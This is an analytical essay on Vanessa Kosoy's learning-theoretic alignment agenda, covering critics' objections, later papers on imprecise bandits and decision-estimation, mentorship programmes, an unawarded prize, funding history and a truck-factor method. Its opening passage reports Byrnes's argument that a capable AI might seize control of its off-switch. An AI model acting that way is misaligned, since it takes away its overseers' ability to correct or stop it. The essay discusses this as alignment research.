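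Byrnes's objection is about the part that makes the predictions. To predict how a new idea in a technical field will turn out, the AI has to come up with the idea and work through its consequences. He argues that this takes an AI that sets itself subgoals, plans what to study and learns which of its own thoughts are productive. By default, such an AI might find it useful to take control of its off-switch. If only a special safety feature prevents this, no proof can show that AIs without the feature perform well. A proof would have to address the alignment problem directly, and he was suspicious of an approach in which that problem hardly seemed to come up.

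Kosoy answered with her comparison to cryptography. A security proof takes a lot of work to find, but it covers every attack within its model, including ones nobody has thought of. She agreed that advanced AI has to learn how to think, and said she was trying to formalise exactly this. She also uses the failures Byrnes worries about to check whether her models have assumed a problem away.

The analogy shows that a general proof can rule out specific failures without listing them, but not that anyone can find such a proof for an AI that invents its own concepts, which is what Byrnes doubts. Matolcsi was deciding whether to work on the LTA, whereas Byrnes already had his own programme. Byrnes also thought that no existing plan would definitely work, and he wanted Kosoy to continue and have more resources. Someone can therefore accept his criticism and still think that more people should work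 on the agenda.

### What the later papers changed

Kosoy has published many more academic papers since these criticisms. Kosoy's page on the bibliography site csauthors.net lists eight entries from 2019 to 2026, six of them from 2024 or later. Two of the six are versions of the same work on imprecise bandits, which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The paper with Appel on robust decisions appeared the same year at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), one of the field's main conferences.

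In the bandit paper's main case, the arms are linearly related, so trying one gives the agent information about others. Its total regret then grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, even if the adversary changes its choices from round to round.

The COLT paper is much more general. Foster and colleagues had introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, which can be calculated from a set of hypotheses. Roughly, it measures how much reward an agent has to give up while it still can't tell which hypothesis is true. If good actions also reveal a lot, the coefficient is small and the agent loses little reward while learning. For a very wide range of problems, the coefficient gives an upper limit on the regret of a good algorithm and a nearby lower limit that no algorithm can beat. Appel and Kosoy prove a similar theorem for hypotheses that are credal sets, with somewhat looser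 limits.

Their proof also bears on a suggestion Byrnes made in 2021, that prediction markets in which each trader bets only on what it knows about might solve the realizability problem as well as infra-Bayesianism does. Garrabrant's logical induction works in a similar way. Kosoy objected that it was unclear how to use this method for an agent that acts rather than just forecasts. According to the announcement *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025), the algorithm behind the upper limit forms its beliefs much as Garrabrant's method does and then acts on them, so the two approaches are more closely related than either Byrnes or Kosoy seems to have expected.

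Two preprints are further from the agents that critics had in mind. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy studies a learner that may name several possible answers at once. She proves that for any set of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes either stays roughly constant, grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, or grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) presents efficient algorithms for predicting highly repetitive sequences. This work falls under the agenda's problem of limited computing power, which Matolcsi had said had received little research so far.

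These papers weaken the complaint that the theory has few results. Reviewers at a learning theory conference have no particular reason to care about infra-Bayesianism, so the papers' acceptance suggests that at least some of its theorems answer questions that interest other people. By Matolcsi's standard, this brings those theorems closer to external results. The papers don't resolve his doubts about whether real AI will resemble an ideal agent.

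The papers also do little to support the claims about alignment. A regret bound limits how badly an agent pursues its objective, whatever the objective is, and Byrnes reports that Kosoy herself sees this kind of research as equally relevant to making AI more capable. Safety also requires an objective that is safe to pursue, such as the Hippocratic principle, and an efficient algorithm that works with hypotheses rich enough for the real world, and the theorems on bandits and robust decisions provide neither.

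There are only a few signs that academic publication has brought in other researchers. The bibliography site gives Kosoy no known Erdős number, meaning it records no chain of co-authors linking her to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many academics have one, so her co-authors may come mostly from outside established academic networks, although the site's records may be incomplete. The COLT paper extends a framework that Foster and colleagues built independently, so there the agenda borrowed from academia. Two 2026 papers that the site does not list among Kosoy's are more encouraging. One builds and tests infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agents. The other, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, examines how much computing power such problems require, which Byrnes wondered about in 2021.

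## What the mentorship programmes produced

Fifteen people wrote the 2026 paper that builds and tests infra-Bayesian agents. Fourteen of them were trainees in a mentorship programme, where someone other than Kosoy mentored them. Kosoy has taken trainees through MATS since the winter of 2022, and in 2025 and 2026 she also looked for trainees outside MATS.

These programmes are the closest thing to a test of the three explanations for the agenda's small size. Scholars who get in already know much of the mathematics and can ask the founder about anything unclear in the texts. If they leave anyway, the more likely reason is their view of the agenda's prospects or the lack of a job afterwards.

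### Inside the MATS stream

Applicants to Kosoy's stream have to solve a set of mathematical problems. After one round closed, a reader asked how Kosoy had meant people to approach them. The reader could probably have written tedious proofs for the first and third problems but had found no method for the second, and wondered what skill the questions tested.

MATS describes the mentoring as a weekly one-hour group video call, a shared Slack workspace where Kosoy usually answers within a day or two, and detailed feedback on drafts. Scholars usually write up one of Kosoy's ideas for the Alignment Forum. The calls total about 13 hours over three months, and the scholars share that time, so most of the teaching has to happen in writing.

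The stream's page also links to Matolcsi's mostly critical review, so people who find his objections decisive can choose not to apply. Later scholars should therefore be more likely to stay than his own cohort was.

### The first cohort

When Kosoy advertised the next round in October 2023, she linked to three pieces of work by her winter 2022 scholars and wrote that the most impressive one was still unpublished. She added that one scholar from that cohort now held a long-term position working on the agenda.

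This was almost certainly Gergely Szücs. Around the end of 2023, ALTER (which spells his name Szucs) reported that a new project in the United States had hired him to do mathematical alignment research. ALTER supported the project but was formally independent of it. Szücs already had a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford. He wrote a post on quantum logic for a MATS research sprint in February 2023, another on infra-Bayesian logic that July, and a long one on the interpretation of quantum mechanics in February 2024.

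The last of these concerns how an agent should value outcomes if quantum mechanics is true. If the agent believes in many possible worlds and plans for the worst of them, it gives a world with almost no amplitude (the quantity from which physicists calculate probabilities) as much weight as one with nearly all of it. The agent could instead turn the amplitudes into probabilities and take an average, but Szücs, who posts as Yegreg, objects that the result depends on which set of worlds the agent chose to count and how it describes them.

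Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to avoid this by attaching losses to computations. An agent that cares about a certain mind asks whether the universe is running that mind's computation, a question that makes sense under very different theories of physics. Szücs says that this focus on computations carries the agent's values from one theory to another. The agent needs infra-Bayesianism because it can't assign sensible probabilities to some computations, such as those that involve its own source code.

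ALTER expected Szücs to move on to regret bounds for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, possibly using decision-estimation coefficients. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy published a paper on robust decisions that uses such coefficients. Szücs is not a co-author, so it is hard to tell what came of his own attempt.

Matolcsi, who gave the fullest explanation of why he left, was in the same cohort as the scholar who stayed longest. Viktoria Malyasova's post on population games came out two weeks after Matolcsi's review, which would fit a project from the same winter, but it isn't clear whether she was one of the scholars.

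### The second cohort

Kosoy joined the winter 2023 round of MATS at the last moment, so the original announcement did not mention her stream. She had also planned to bring researchers to Israel for short internships, but postponed the programme indefinitely because of the war. Two projects by MATS scholars appeared the following spring.

Hanna Gabor's post on infra-Bayesian haggling describes learning agents that play the same game repeatedly. Each agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses about how the others behave. It discards any that past play has contradicted, picks one of the remaining hypotheses under which it could get the highest reward, and does whatever is best if that hypothesis is true. When play contradicts that hypothesis, the agent picks another.

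In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two of Gabor's agents begin by defecting, because the most lucrative hypothesis is that the opponent will tolerate this. Both find that the hypothesis is false and lower their demands, as a buyer and seller do when they haggle. If the agents are similar enough, they settle on hypotheses under which they mostly cooperate.

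The agents still have to start cooperating at the same time. Gabor's solution is a "password" hypothesis, which predicts that the opponent will cooperate once the agent has played a particular sequence of moves, and will keep cooperating as long as the agent does. If the agents have enough passwords of different lengths, they should eventually finish one at the same moment.

Gabor proves that a sufficiently patient agent does about as well as any true hypothesis in its set guarantees, provided that it can always recover from its earlier moves. The claim that agents end up cooperating is a conjecture, supported by an informal argument in a toy model whose hypotheses contain no probabilities. Gabor writes that the idea came from Kosoy, that the post expands one of Kosoy's drafts, and that it should especially suit readers looking for a research direction.

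Ali Cataltepe worked on measuring the complexity of an environment. Algorithms that learn environments as automata take longer when the automaton has more states, and a short rule can need very many states. For example, a machine that always reports the bit it saw 20 steps ago has to store the last 20 bits, which takes 2^20 states, or about a million. Cataltepe and Kosoy define a language that builds automata out of simpler parts, so that an environment's complexity is closer to the length of its description. They prove elementary results about running time and about what a part of the language can express.

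The forum version, *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (alcatal, 2024), relies on definitions from an earlier post. Kosoy had proposed a compositional language for hypotheses in March 2023, so Cataltepe, like Gabor, seems to have made an existing idea more precise.

It is unclear what Gabor and Cataltepe did next. LessWrong's topic page on infra-Bayesianism lists no second post by Gabor and nothing by Cataltepe, but it also omits the string machines post, so it could easily miss later work. Neither direction was finished. Kosoy put string machines on her list of project ideas in 2025, and the CORAL grant request lists settings with several agents as a main focus.

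### A course and a cancelled summer

By the summer of 2024, Szücs was teaching. He wrote a set of questions for an AI safety workshop, and at the end of the workshop the organisers decided to design a course that would prepare people to answer them. The full course would have been long, so they planned a six-week trial first. The announcement, signed only with the first names Gergely and Kōshin, came out in January 2025. Szücs would lecture, and Kōshin, from the Monastic Academy, would help with logistics.

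Participants in the trial would spend an hour a week on a lecture, an hour on discussion and about two hours on problems, for a total of 24 hours, roughly a sixth of a one-semester university course. The organisers wanted people with the mathematical skill of a university mathematics major, with or without the degree, and asked applicants to attempt one fairly easy question and one hard one. The trial was to cover early topics in learning theory, leaving infra-Bayesianism for the longer course that might follow.

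The fee was $200, but participants would get $25 back for each week they attended and the last $50 when they finished. Someone who stopped after two weeks would lose $150. This was a sensible precaution in a field where Kosoy's first three mentees had all dropped out. A grant from ARIA, a British research funding agency, covered the refunds.

The organisers did not announce how many people enrolled or finished. The announcement drew 33 comments, so there was some interest. When someone asked about later runs, Szücs replied that he had no concrete plans. He added that the lectures might be recorded and released, and that Kosoy's summer programme could be a good way to study the material further.

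That programme was to run from May 31 to August 31, 2025, for two to four people, who would receive a stipend, have weekly video calls with Kosoy and meet for a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. A newcomer could have gone from the course to the summer programme and perhaps to a paid position. But the course ended in the last full week of April and summer applications closed on May 1, so anyone who wanted to finish the course before deciding had only a few days to apply. Kosoy also planned to send out the admission test while the course was still running. At least one person put off the decision because of the course.

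Kosoy found modest interest in that year's programme and eventually called it off for lack of funding. She had said from the start that she was still working out the money and logistics, which may have discouraged applicants who had to plan months ahead for the summer. A year later, PIBBSS offered participants a stipend of $4,000 a month. At that rate, four participants would have cost $48,000 over three months, before travel and the workshop, or about an eighth of what CORAL reported spending in a year.

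### More than a hundred names

About a year earlier, ALTER reported that it had helped collect the names of people interested in mathematical alignment and had received well over 100 responses, which seems hard to reconcile with modest interest.

The two calls had very different requirements. To join the list, people only had to give their name and basic contact details, and undergraduates were welcome. The LTA was also just one of seven lines of work named in the call for the list. Others included MIRI's agent foundations, Paul Christiano's theoretical research and developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in a model during training. If 100 people had divided evenly among the seven, about 14 would have been mainly interested in the LTA. Only some of those would have proved an original theorem, and fewer would also have had a free summer, so two to four suitable applicants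 would not be surprising.

The people behind the list hoped to use it for conferences, seminars and job openings. One of them wrote that the usual way into such research was a doctorate, a master's degree or a programme like MATS. ALTER began putting people on the list in touch with each other. A count of those on the list who heard about the 2025 programme and decided against it would be useful, because it would be the closest available estimate of how many people knew of the field but turned down this part of it.

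### PIBBSS in 2026

Kosoy's next opportunity was the PIBBSS fellowship. Its organiser, PrincInt, said it offered three months in London from June, $4,000 a month and help with housing. Kosoy told applicants that CORAL might offer exceptional fellows another paid fellowship afterwards if it had the money.

PrincInt's application deadline was January 14, 2026. A list on *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* dates her call for applicants to the same day, so unless PrincInt extended the deadline, people who learned of it from her post had less than a day to apply. Her MATS stream had also started late in 2023, and the 2025 call came out before she had a budget or a project list. The way Kosoy announced the programmes may therefore partly explain the modest interest, and that is much easier to fix than a shortage of mathematicians.

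PIBBSS is also an odd place to look for people who prove theorems, because it recruits researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and political theory. It may apply its own criteria in addition to Kosoy's.

There is no public record of who, if anyone, worked with Kosoy that summer, or of any offer from CORAL to a fellow. CORAL did gain a researcher at some point, Vinayak Pathak, who had asked Kosoy for a project list in 2025. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, which he and Kosoy published in October 2026, lists him under CORAL. The date would fit a summer fellowship, but he may equally have joined another way.

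The paper improves on Kosoy's earlier work, which gave a square-root limit on regret but no guarantee that a computer could run the method in a reasonable time. Pathak and Kosoy find a special case where it can, in which the rewards are linear and unknown linear equations connect each arm to the average outcomes the adversary may choose.

The simplest version of their method plays one arm for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√*n*. The method keeps a region of average outcomes that look possible so far, picks the arm with the best worst case within that region, and enlarges the region when a block's average falls outside it. Over *T* rounds, the regret is at most about *n* + *T*/√*n*. With a million rounds and blocks of 10,000, this bound is 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The full algorithm reduces the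 regret to the order of √*T*, which is 1,000 here.

Pathak and Kosoy also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so fast algorithms for them probably don't exist. This matters for the agenda because its agents need hypotheses that are both rich and efficient to compute with. A newcomer with training in theoretical computer science can contribute this kind of result without first mastering infra-Bayesian physicalism.

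### A programme without the founder

The trainees who built infra-Bayesian agents took part in the spring 2026 round of SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), a three-month, part-time, remote programme. Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago mentored them. A workshop at a reinforcement learning conference accepted the resulting paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, which Kosoy did not co-author.

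A general infra-Bayesian belief is an infinite set, which no program can store, so the team kept only the corners of the set. If an agent knows that the chance of drawing a red ball is somewhere between 0 and 1/4, the worst case for any bet on the colour lies at one end of that range, so the program needs to store only two distributions. The update rule turns straight lines into straight lines, so it creates no new corners as the agent learns.

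The team first confirmed that the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when its belief has a single corner. They then tested it on problems where ordinary learners struggle. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents in an environment that no single distribution describes, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. These were very simple decisions, in which the agent's actions do not change the state of its world.

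The paper cites Gelb's introduction several times, which suggests that better explanations help people get started. The round also introduced more newcomers to the theory than MATS did, counting only the MATS scholars whose names are public. This was possible partly because finite problems need far less mathematics, and partly because the founder did not have to supervise anyone.

### How many stayed

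| Programme | Intake | Output | Still working on the agenda a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2022 | Unknown, at least 2 | At least 4 pieces of work, one still unpublished in October 2023 | 1 (Szücs) |
| MATS, winter 2023 | Unknown, probably at least 2 | Posts by Gabor and Cataltepe | None known |
| Online course, spring 2025 | Unknown | None expected | Unknown |
| Kosoy's programme, summer 2025 | None (cancelled) | None | None |
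| SPAR, spring 2026 | 14 | Workshop paper and code | Too early |
| PIBBSS, summer 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Too early |

One of the four MATS scholars named here is known to have stayed for at least a year. That is better than Kosoy's first attempt at mentoring, when none of the three stayed, but both groups are tiny. If every scholar had the same chance of staying, one out of four would be consistent with a chance of anywhere from about 1% to 80%. The true share is probably below a quarter, because the count leaves out scholars who published nothing under their own names.

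Even Szücs may have stopped working on the agenda. He was still working on it in January 2025, two years after he started. But in the undated CORAL grant request, Kosoy lists only herself and Appel as the team and asks for money to hire a third person. Szücs had a different employer, so his absence from the list doesn't prove that he had stopped.

It is also hard to tell how much the programmes taught the people who did well. Szücs had a doctorate before he met Kosoy, and the admission problems favour people like him. MATS may have found a capable researcher and given him a reason to work on this agenda, which is valuable but different from training one. Ogren, who made one of the largest recent changes to the theory with *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, is not known to have taken part in any of these programmes.

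A fair comparison would follow the applicants Kosoy narrowly rejected and see how many contributed anyway. The programmes have so few places that collecting enough cases would take many years. The cancelled 2025 programme offers a small substitute, since everyone who applied missed out for a reason unrelated to their ability, though only Kosoy has the list of applicants. If several of these applicants joined the agenda anyway, the programmes matter less than they seem to.

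We can't tell why a scholar left just from the fact that they did. Matolcsi explained that his reasons concerned the value of the theory, but for the others there may simply have been no job. Szücs could stay because somebody had money to hire him when his fellowship ended, and there may have been no such money for the next cohort.

### Finishing a project and choosing one

A scholar can complete a good project without being able to say what the next one should be. Gabor expanded a draft by Kosoy, and Cataltepe worked within a framework Kosoy had proposed. Both wrote up what they had proved and what remained open, as scholars in the stream are asked to do, but someone else had decided that their questions were worth asking.

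Szücs got further, because he could write problems that taught other people the subject. But writing exercises is different from choosing research questions, since someone who writes an exercise normally knows that it has an answer.

Matolcsi probably showed the most independent judgement of any MATS scholar. He worked out for himself what the performance guarantees cover, and he argued that the monotonicity principle follows from weaker assumptions than Kosoy's, which raised a new problem for the agenda. The same judgement led him to conclude that he should work on something else. A programme that teaches people to judge an agenda will lose some of them for this reason.

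People who leave can still be useful to the field as critics. A widely read plan by the researcher known as Davidad referred to an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario". A commenter who had studied the theory under Kosoy for half a year had no idea what this meant, and reported that Kosoy could not guess either. Another reader suggested it might be a demonstration of the plan inside a video game. Few other readers could have known that the phrase had no established meaning in the theory.

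In 2026, Rapoport's group programmed an infra-Bayesian agent and found a way to store its beliefs. This is the best sign that people other than Kosoy can choose research questions, because none of the nine example projects Kosoy listed in 2025 involves programming such an agent. The group still takes its definitions and update rule from Appel and Kosoy, and it has not yet extended the agent to worlds that change in response to the agent's actions.

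## What prizes, job openings and grants produced

In September 2022, Kosoy tried to find researchers without training them first. On behalf of ALTER, she offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the LTA submitted before October 1, 2023. ALTER would also consider the winner for a research job, and Kosoy wrote that hiring was her main reason for holding the contest. One person entered, and ALTER did not award the prize.

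### A prize meant to find employees

ALTER's published rules list eight topics, including traps, infra-Bayesian logic and population games. An entry had to contain a new theorem that is hard to prove, or a new and unexpected definition with many natural properties. Kosoy gave four examples of earlier results, all her own or Appel's, that would have qualified when they were new. They include the basic definitions of infra-Bayesian physicalism and of inframeasures, so she was asking strangers to match results that the agenda is built on.

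Other rules made entering easier. People could work in teams, submit a forum post or a preprint, and send the same work to a journal, so an academic could enter a paper they were writing anyway. Kosoy promised no mentoring, which she saw as an advantage because the contest would identify people who could work with minimal guidance. She did expect to have time to comment on well-written research proposals, and she or Appel often answered technical questions on a Discord server.

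Kosoy would first choose three finalists. Each of four judges would then give every finalist 0 to 4 points, and the winner would need at least 12 of 16. ALTER named the judges as Shimi, Appel, Filan and Kosoy in a copy of the announcement on another forum. All four knew the subject, as Shimi had written a guide to the theory and Filan had interviewed Kosoy about it. Even if Shimi and Filan both gave full marks, the winner would still need four points from Kosoy and Appel, the theory's founders. So few people were able to judge the work that the founders could hardly have avoided judging it.

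A reader later asked under the announcement whether anyone had entered. The answer was that there had been exactly one submission and that it did not merit the prize. ALTER's later updates announce no winner. (They do mention a winner of something else. ALTER (2025) launched an annual prize for AI safety research done in Israel, and by mid-2026 ALTER had a winner for it, but that prize is not for the LTA.)

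The one submission was almost certainly by Lorxus, whose post "My submission to the ALTER Prize" is dated September 30, 2023 on LessWrong, the last day before the cut-off. The post has 6 points and no comments, so nobody explained there what the entry lacked. Two months earlier, Lorxus, a mathematician, had published a rewrite of the theory, *Untangling Infrabayesianism* (2023), and invited readers to send corrections or job offers. Lorxus has also written about fairly bad experiences seeking grants or a research position, without naming any organisation. The prize was meant to find people much like Lorxus, who had the right training, had studied the theory independently and wanted a job.

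At least one other person, Malyasova, did research on an eligible topic that year. She posted her work on population games in March 2023, but if there was only one submission, she did not enter it. She may have thought it fell short of the standard. The rules also excluded the judges' partners and close relatives, and anyone ALTER employed or supported, so some of the people who knew the agenda best could not take part.

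### The odds a contestant needed

PIBBSS later paid its fellows $4,000 a month, or $12,000 over three months. If someone who already knows the theory needs three months to prove a good enough theorem, they need a 24% chance of winning for the prize to be worth as much on average. A learning theorist who first has to spend about 750 hours on the reading list would take more than seven months in total, and would need a 59% chance. Unlike the prize, the fellowship pays even if the theorem turns out to be false.

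Few people could have been that confident of winning, since there was only one prize, entries had to reach a minimum score, and entrants couldn't know how strong the other entries were. The possibility of a job made the contest more attractive, but ALTER did not guarantee one. The terms were acceptable for someone with savings and a strong interest in the theory, but poor for a postdoc with rent to pay.

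The first reactions to the announcement were friendly. One reader liked the year's notice because they had often heard of contests only after the deadline. The notice solved that problem, which mostly affects people who are already able to enter. Another reader was excited but felt far from good enough to contribute. This fits Kosoy's view that trained people are scarce, though it is only one comment.

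### Contests that asked for less

Several other alignment contests attracted more people, and they differ in what entrants had to know and produce.

| Contest | What entrants had to supply | Entries | Winners | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | Newly published work on alignment | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| Round 2 | The same | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| Round 3 | The same | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
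| Round 4 | The same | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |
| ELK prize | A proposal for solving one stated problem | 197 | 32 | $274,000 |
| Game-theory bounty | An explanation of infra-Bayesianism | Unknown | 1 | $1,110 |
| ALTER prize | A hard theorem or new definition in the LTA | 1 | 0 | None |

The AI Alignment Prize ran from 2017 to 2019. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev offered $5,000 from the researcher Paul Christiano for work that advanced the understanding of alignment and first appeared online within a period of about two months. Entrants could choose their own question and method, so someone with a half-finished idea could finish it and enter.

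The money does not easily explain why the number of entries fell. The payout per entry rose from $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, and the share of entries that won rose from 15% to 40%. The organisers thought that the novelty had worn off and that the prize carried too little prestige. One participant had felt discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to write. Another reader remarked that the winners all seemed to work on alignment full time or to have financial support that allowed them to. One winner replied that he had developed his entry in his spare time, working 5 to 10 hours a week for a few months alongside coursework and other research.

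After this discussion, one of the organisers concluded that beginners need gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes contest, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better. Three years later, ALTER chose a single contest. That may still have been the right format for Kosoy's aim, which was to find a fully trained researcher, but nobody could expect it to train beginners.

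The AI Alignment Prize had one large effect on the LTA, prompting Kosoy to write down ideas she already had. She wrote afterwards that without it she would probably not have written the essay that set out the agenda, or would have written it much later. She is usually reluctant to publish anything that lacks non-trivial theorems, but this prize seemed a suitable place for an essay without them. The essay would probably have failed the stricter requirements of the ALTER prize.

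ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Entrants had to understand this one problem and propose a solution, but they did not have to prove that it worked. The judges chose 32 winners, who received over $8,500 each on average. The easier entry requirements explain only part of the difference between ELK's 197 entries and ALTER's one, because the ELK prizes also totaled more than five times what ALTER offered, and far more people were already interested in the problem.

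The game-theory bounty is a closer comparison because it also concerned infra-Bayesianism. In March 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, suspected that the theory was ordinary game theory in needlessly abstract language. On his reading, the worst case is an adversary's best move. This gives another reason why credal sets are convex, since an adversary that may choose either of two distributions may also toss a coin to decide between them. Kosoy had told him in person that this view basically works.

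Wentworth offered $500 for a translation of the main definitions and results into such terms, and other people added $980. The deadline was about five weeks away. He counted his own three-paragraph sketch as an entry, so he would pay others only if they improved on it. He admitted that $500 was probably too little for the work.

No entry did exactly what he had asked. He paid 75% of the pool to Matolcsi, whose non-technical explanation he considered the best conceptual account so far, although it never connected the ideas to the mathematics. Matolcsi had posted it a few days before the deadline, two months after his critical review. Matolcsi had already learned the theory at MATS, so the explanation took him far less work than it would have taken a beginner. The bounty produced a useful text quickly and cheaply but brought nobody into the agenda.

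Wentworth could also pay for partial success, which ALTER's rules did not allow. Kosoy had offered to comment on research proposals. Paying a few hundred dollars for each good one would have rewarded people before they had a theorem and shown her who was interested. Instead, she learned almost nothing about those who considered entering but gave up.

ALTER has not said what happened to the unclaimed $50,000. At PIBBSS's rates, the sum would have paid the stipends for all four places in the summer programme that Kosoy cancelled in 2025 for lack of money.

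### Two newcomers on a salary

A job spares a researcher most of the risk of competing for a prize. In mid-2022, ALTER (2022) reported two grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one for its general work and one to hire a researcher for Kosoy's agenda. This time, ALTER filled the paid opening within months. A mathematician had already accepted its offer and would probably start in September or October.

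FTX went bankrupt that November. ALTER reported in its next update that the mathematician, Vadim Weinstein, was working with Kosoy and that it was excited about potential progress. ALTER stopped using the FTX grant, kept it in a separate account, and had to find other money for Weinstein's salary. Because of the grant, its bank also barred it from taking money from international organisations, so it could not collect other grants it had won. ALTER later returned everything it had not spent or committed, about two thirds of the original sum.

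By mid-2023, ALTER (2023) had listed the hire among its missteps and called it "not as successful as hoped", without saying what had gone wrong. Weinstein had been there for less than a year, and for much of that time it was unclear who would pay him, so the result is weak evidence about his ability. ALTER planned for Kosoy to give future researchers more interaction and guidance, and to hire people only once she understood their concrete plans. It also wanted a research manager but had no money for one.

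The prize, which was still open, was meant to find people who needed little guidance. If ALTER drew the right lesson from its first hire, such people are rarer than Kosoy had assumed, or the agenda is harder to work on alone. Either way, each new researcher takes up more of her time, and funding their salary doesn't free up that time.

ALTER had also found replacement money by then. The winner of a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them decides where all of it goes, had promised to fund one researcher. ALTER was looking for someone in mid-2023, and around the end of the year the affiliated project in the United States hired Szücs. Szücs came from Kosoy's own MATS stream, which suggests that few outsiders were ready to start, though a gap of about six months is normal for such a specialised job.

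In July 2025, ALTER reported that Szücs had also decided to leave, to pursue interests unrelated to mathematics or AI alignment. He had worked on the agenda for about two and a half years. None of the three explanations fits him, because he had the training, understood the theory well enough to teach it and had a salary. His change of interests is enough to explain his departure, though he may also have come to doubt the theory's value.

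The American project's other hire was Appel. According to ALTER (2024), it hired him while MIRI was moving away from mathematical research. Appel was already Kosoy's collaborator, so his salary kept a researcher in the agenda but did not bring in a new one. Kosoy later described the CORAL team as herself and Appel, so neither of the two newcomers who had been paid to join was on it.

### Where the money came from

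Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has had substantial funding since 2023, though from many sources and usually for a year or two at a time. Around the end of 2023, ALTER announced grants totalling $339,900, of which $316,900 came from Lightspeed Grants for learning-theoretic research and mathematical alignment. ALTER had enough for its core work in 2024 but no money for additional programmes outside learning theory, so Kosoy's agenda was better funded than the rest of the organisation.

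ARIA, the British agency that paid for the refunds in Szücs's course, became a major supporter in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. According to ALTER, the contract is with Ashgro, an American organisation that administers projects for others. ALTER is a subcontractor and employs Kosoy, who leads the research. This arrangement let Kosoy manage a team in the United States from Israel, but it added some administrative work for a very small group.

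By mid-2025, Kosoy's team had become a separate organisation with new funding, according to the same update that reported Szücs's departure. That summer's mentorship programme was nevertheless cancelled. The grants may have covered salaries for agreed research but not trainees' stipends and a workshop. Kosoy did mentor Matthias Mayer that summer through PIBBSS, so at least one suitable trainee was available when another organisation ran the programme.

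Kosoy posted a request to fund a third CORAL researcher on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. It raised nothing and has no comments. She probably wrote it after Szücs left, since it does not mention him. The roughly $400,000 that CORAL had spent in the past year came from ARIA, the donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund had paid Kosoy directly.

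A budget of $400,000 a year is not small for a group of this size. If it paid mainly for two people and their costs, a third person would have cost up to $200,000 more. Donors on Manifund may have expected the large funders to cover this, or been unable to judge the agenda. They also had no candidate to assess, because Kosoy was asking for money to find one. The first risk she listed was failing to find anyone suitable.

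The group's position has since improved. In its mid-2026 update, ALTER reported that money from AISI, ARIA and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy would support Kosoy and her research team until about the end of 2027. ALTER does not say how many posts this covers, but Pathak may hold one of them.

Through *The Alignment Project*, AISI let researchers apply for up to £1 million for research they proposed themselves. The winners receive the money before they have results. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round and chose 60 projects, in fields that include mathematics and learning theory. Only some of the applicants could have worked on the LTA, but many researchers are evidently willing to move towards alignment if they can bring their own questions. AISI does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, so CORAL can't count on another round when the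 present funding ends.

### Too little money or too few candidates

In a review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* written after her lectures came out in October 2024, Kosoy still named competent researchers as the bottleneck. The unawarded prize is the best evidence for this, because $50,000 was on offer for a year and no entry was good enough. The 2023 search is weaker evidence, since ALTER had been promised funding for a salary before it had a researcher.

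But the response to the prize doesn't separate people who were unable to enter from people who had better things to do. A mathematician who shared Matolcsi's doubts would have ignored the prize, and so would one who agreed with Kosoy but needed a regular income. If ALTER had instead offered ten capable mathematicians three months' pay to work on the same topics, the number who accepted would have been a much better measure of interest.

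Lack of money is the stated cause in only one case, the 2025 programme, although it also disrupted the first hire and left the Manifund appeal unfilled. None of these cases shows that a qualified person was waiting for a job. The programme had attracted only modest interest, the first hire already had the job, and the appeal did not name anyone. More money would have paid for a summer of training for two to four people, and perhaps a salary for one of them afterwards. That would have been a large gain for a core team of two or three, but it would not have staffed the 18 research directions in Kosoy's report.

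The two shortages also make each other worse. Few people will spend a year learning a specialised theory without some prospect of a job, and donors rarely pay for a job that has no candidate. ALTER's decision to wait for concrete plans before hiring is sensible, but it means that someone has to develop those plans unpaid or that another organisation has to pay for the months it takes, as MATS did for Szücs. CORAL could also pay for this time if it kept one salary free for whoever turns up. It has support until about the end of 2027, so it is in a better position to try this than ALTER was in 2022.

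## How far the agenda depends on its founder

The size of the LTA's core team is only an upper limit on its bus factor, because a headcount doesn't show who could continue the work if somebody left. Software researchers estimate the bus factor from a project's history, and their method also works, roughly, on a list of posts and papers.

### How to calculate a truck factor

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, begin by working out who could maintain each file of a program. Every developer who has changed a file gets a score for it:

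score = 3.293 + 1.098 × *F* + 0.164 × *D* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *A*)

Here *F* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, *D* is the number of changes the developer made to it, and *A* is the number of changes everyone else made. Suppose Ann created a file and made 10 changes to it, and Ben made 20. Ann scores 5.05 and Ben 5.80. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file, so both are authors.

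The method then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until more than half of the files have no author left. The number of developers removed is the truck factor. Computer scientists call such a method greedy because it removes the developer with the most files at each step without checking whether another combination would work better.

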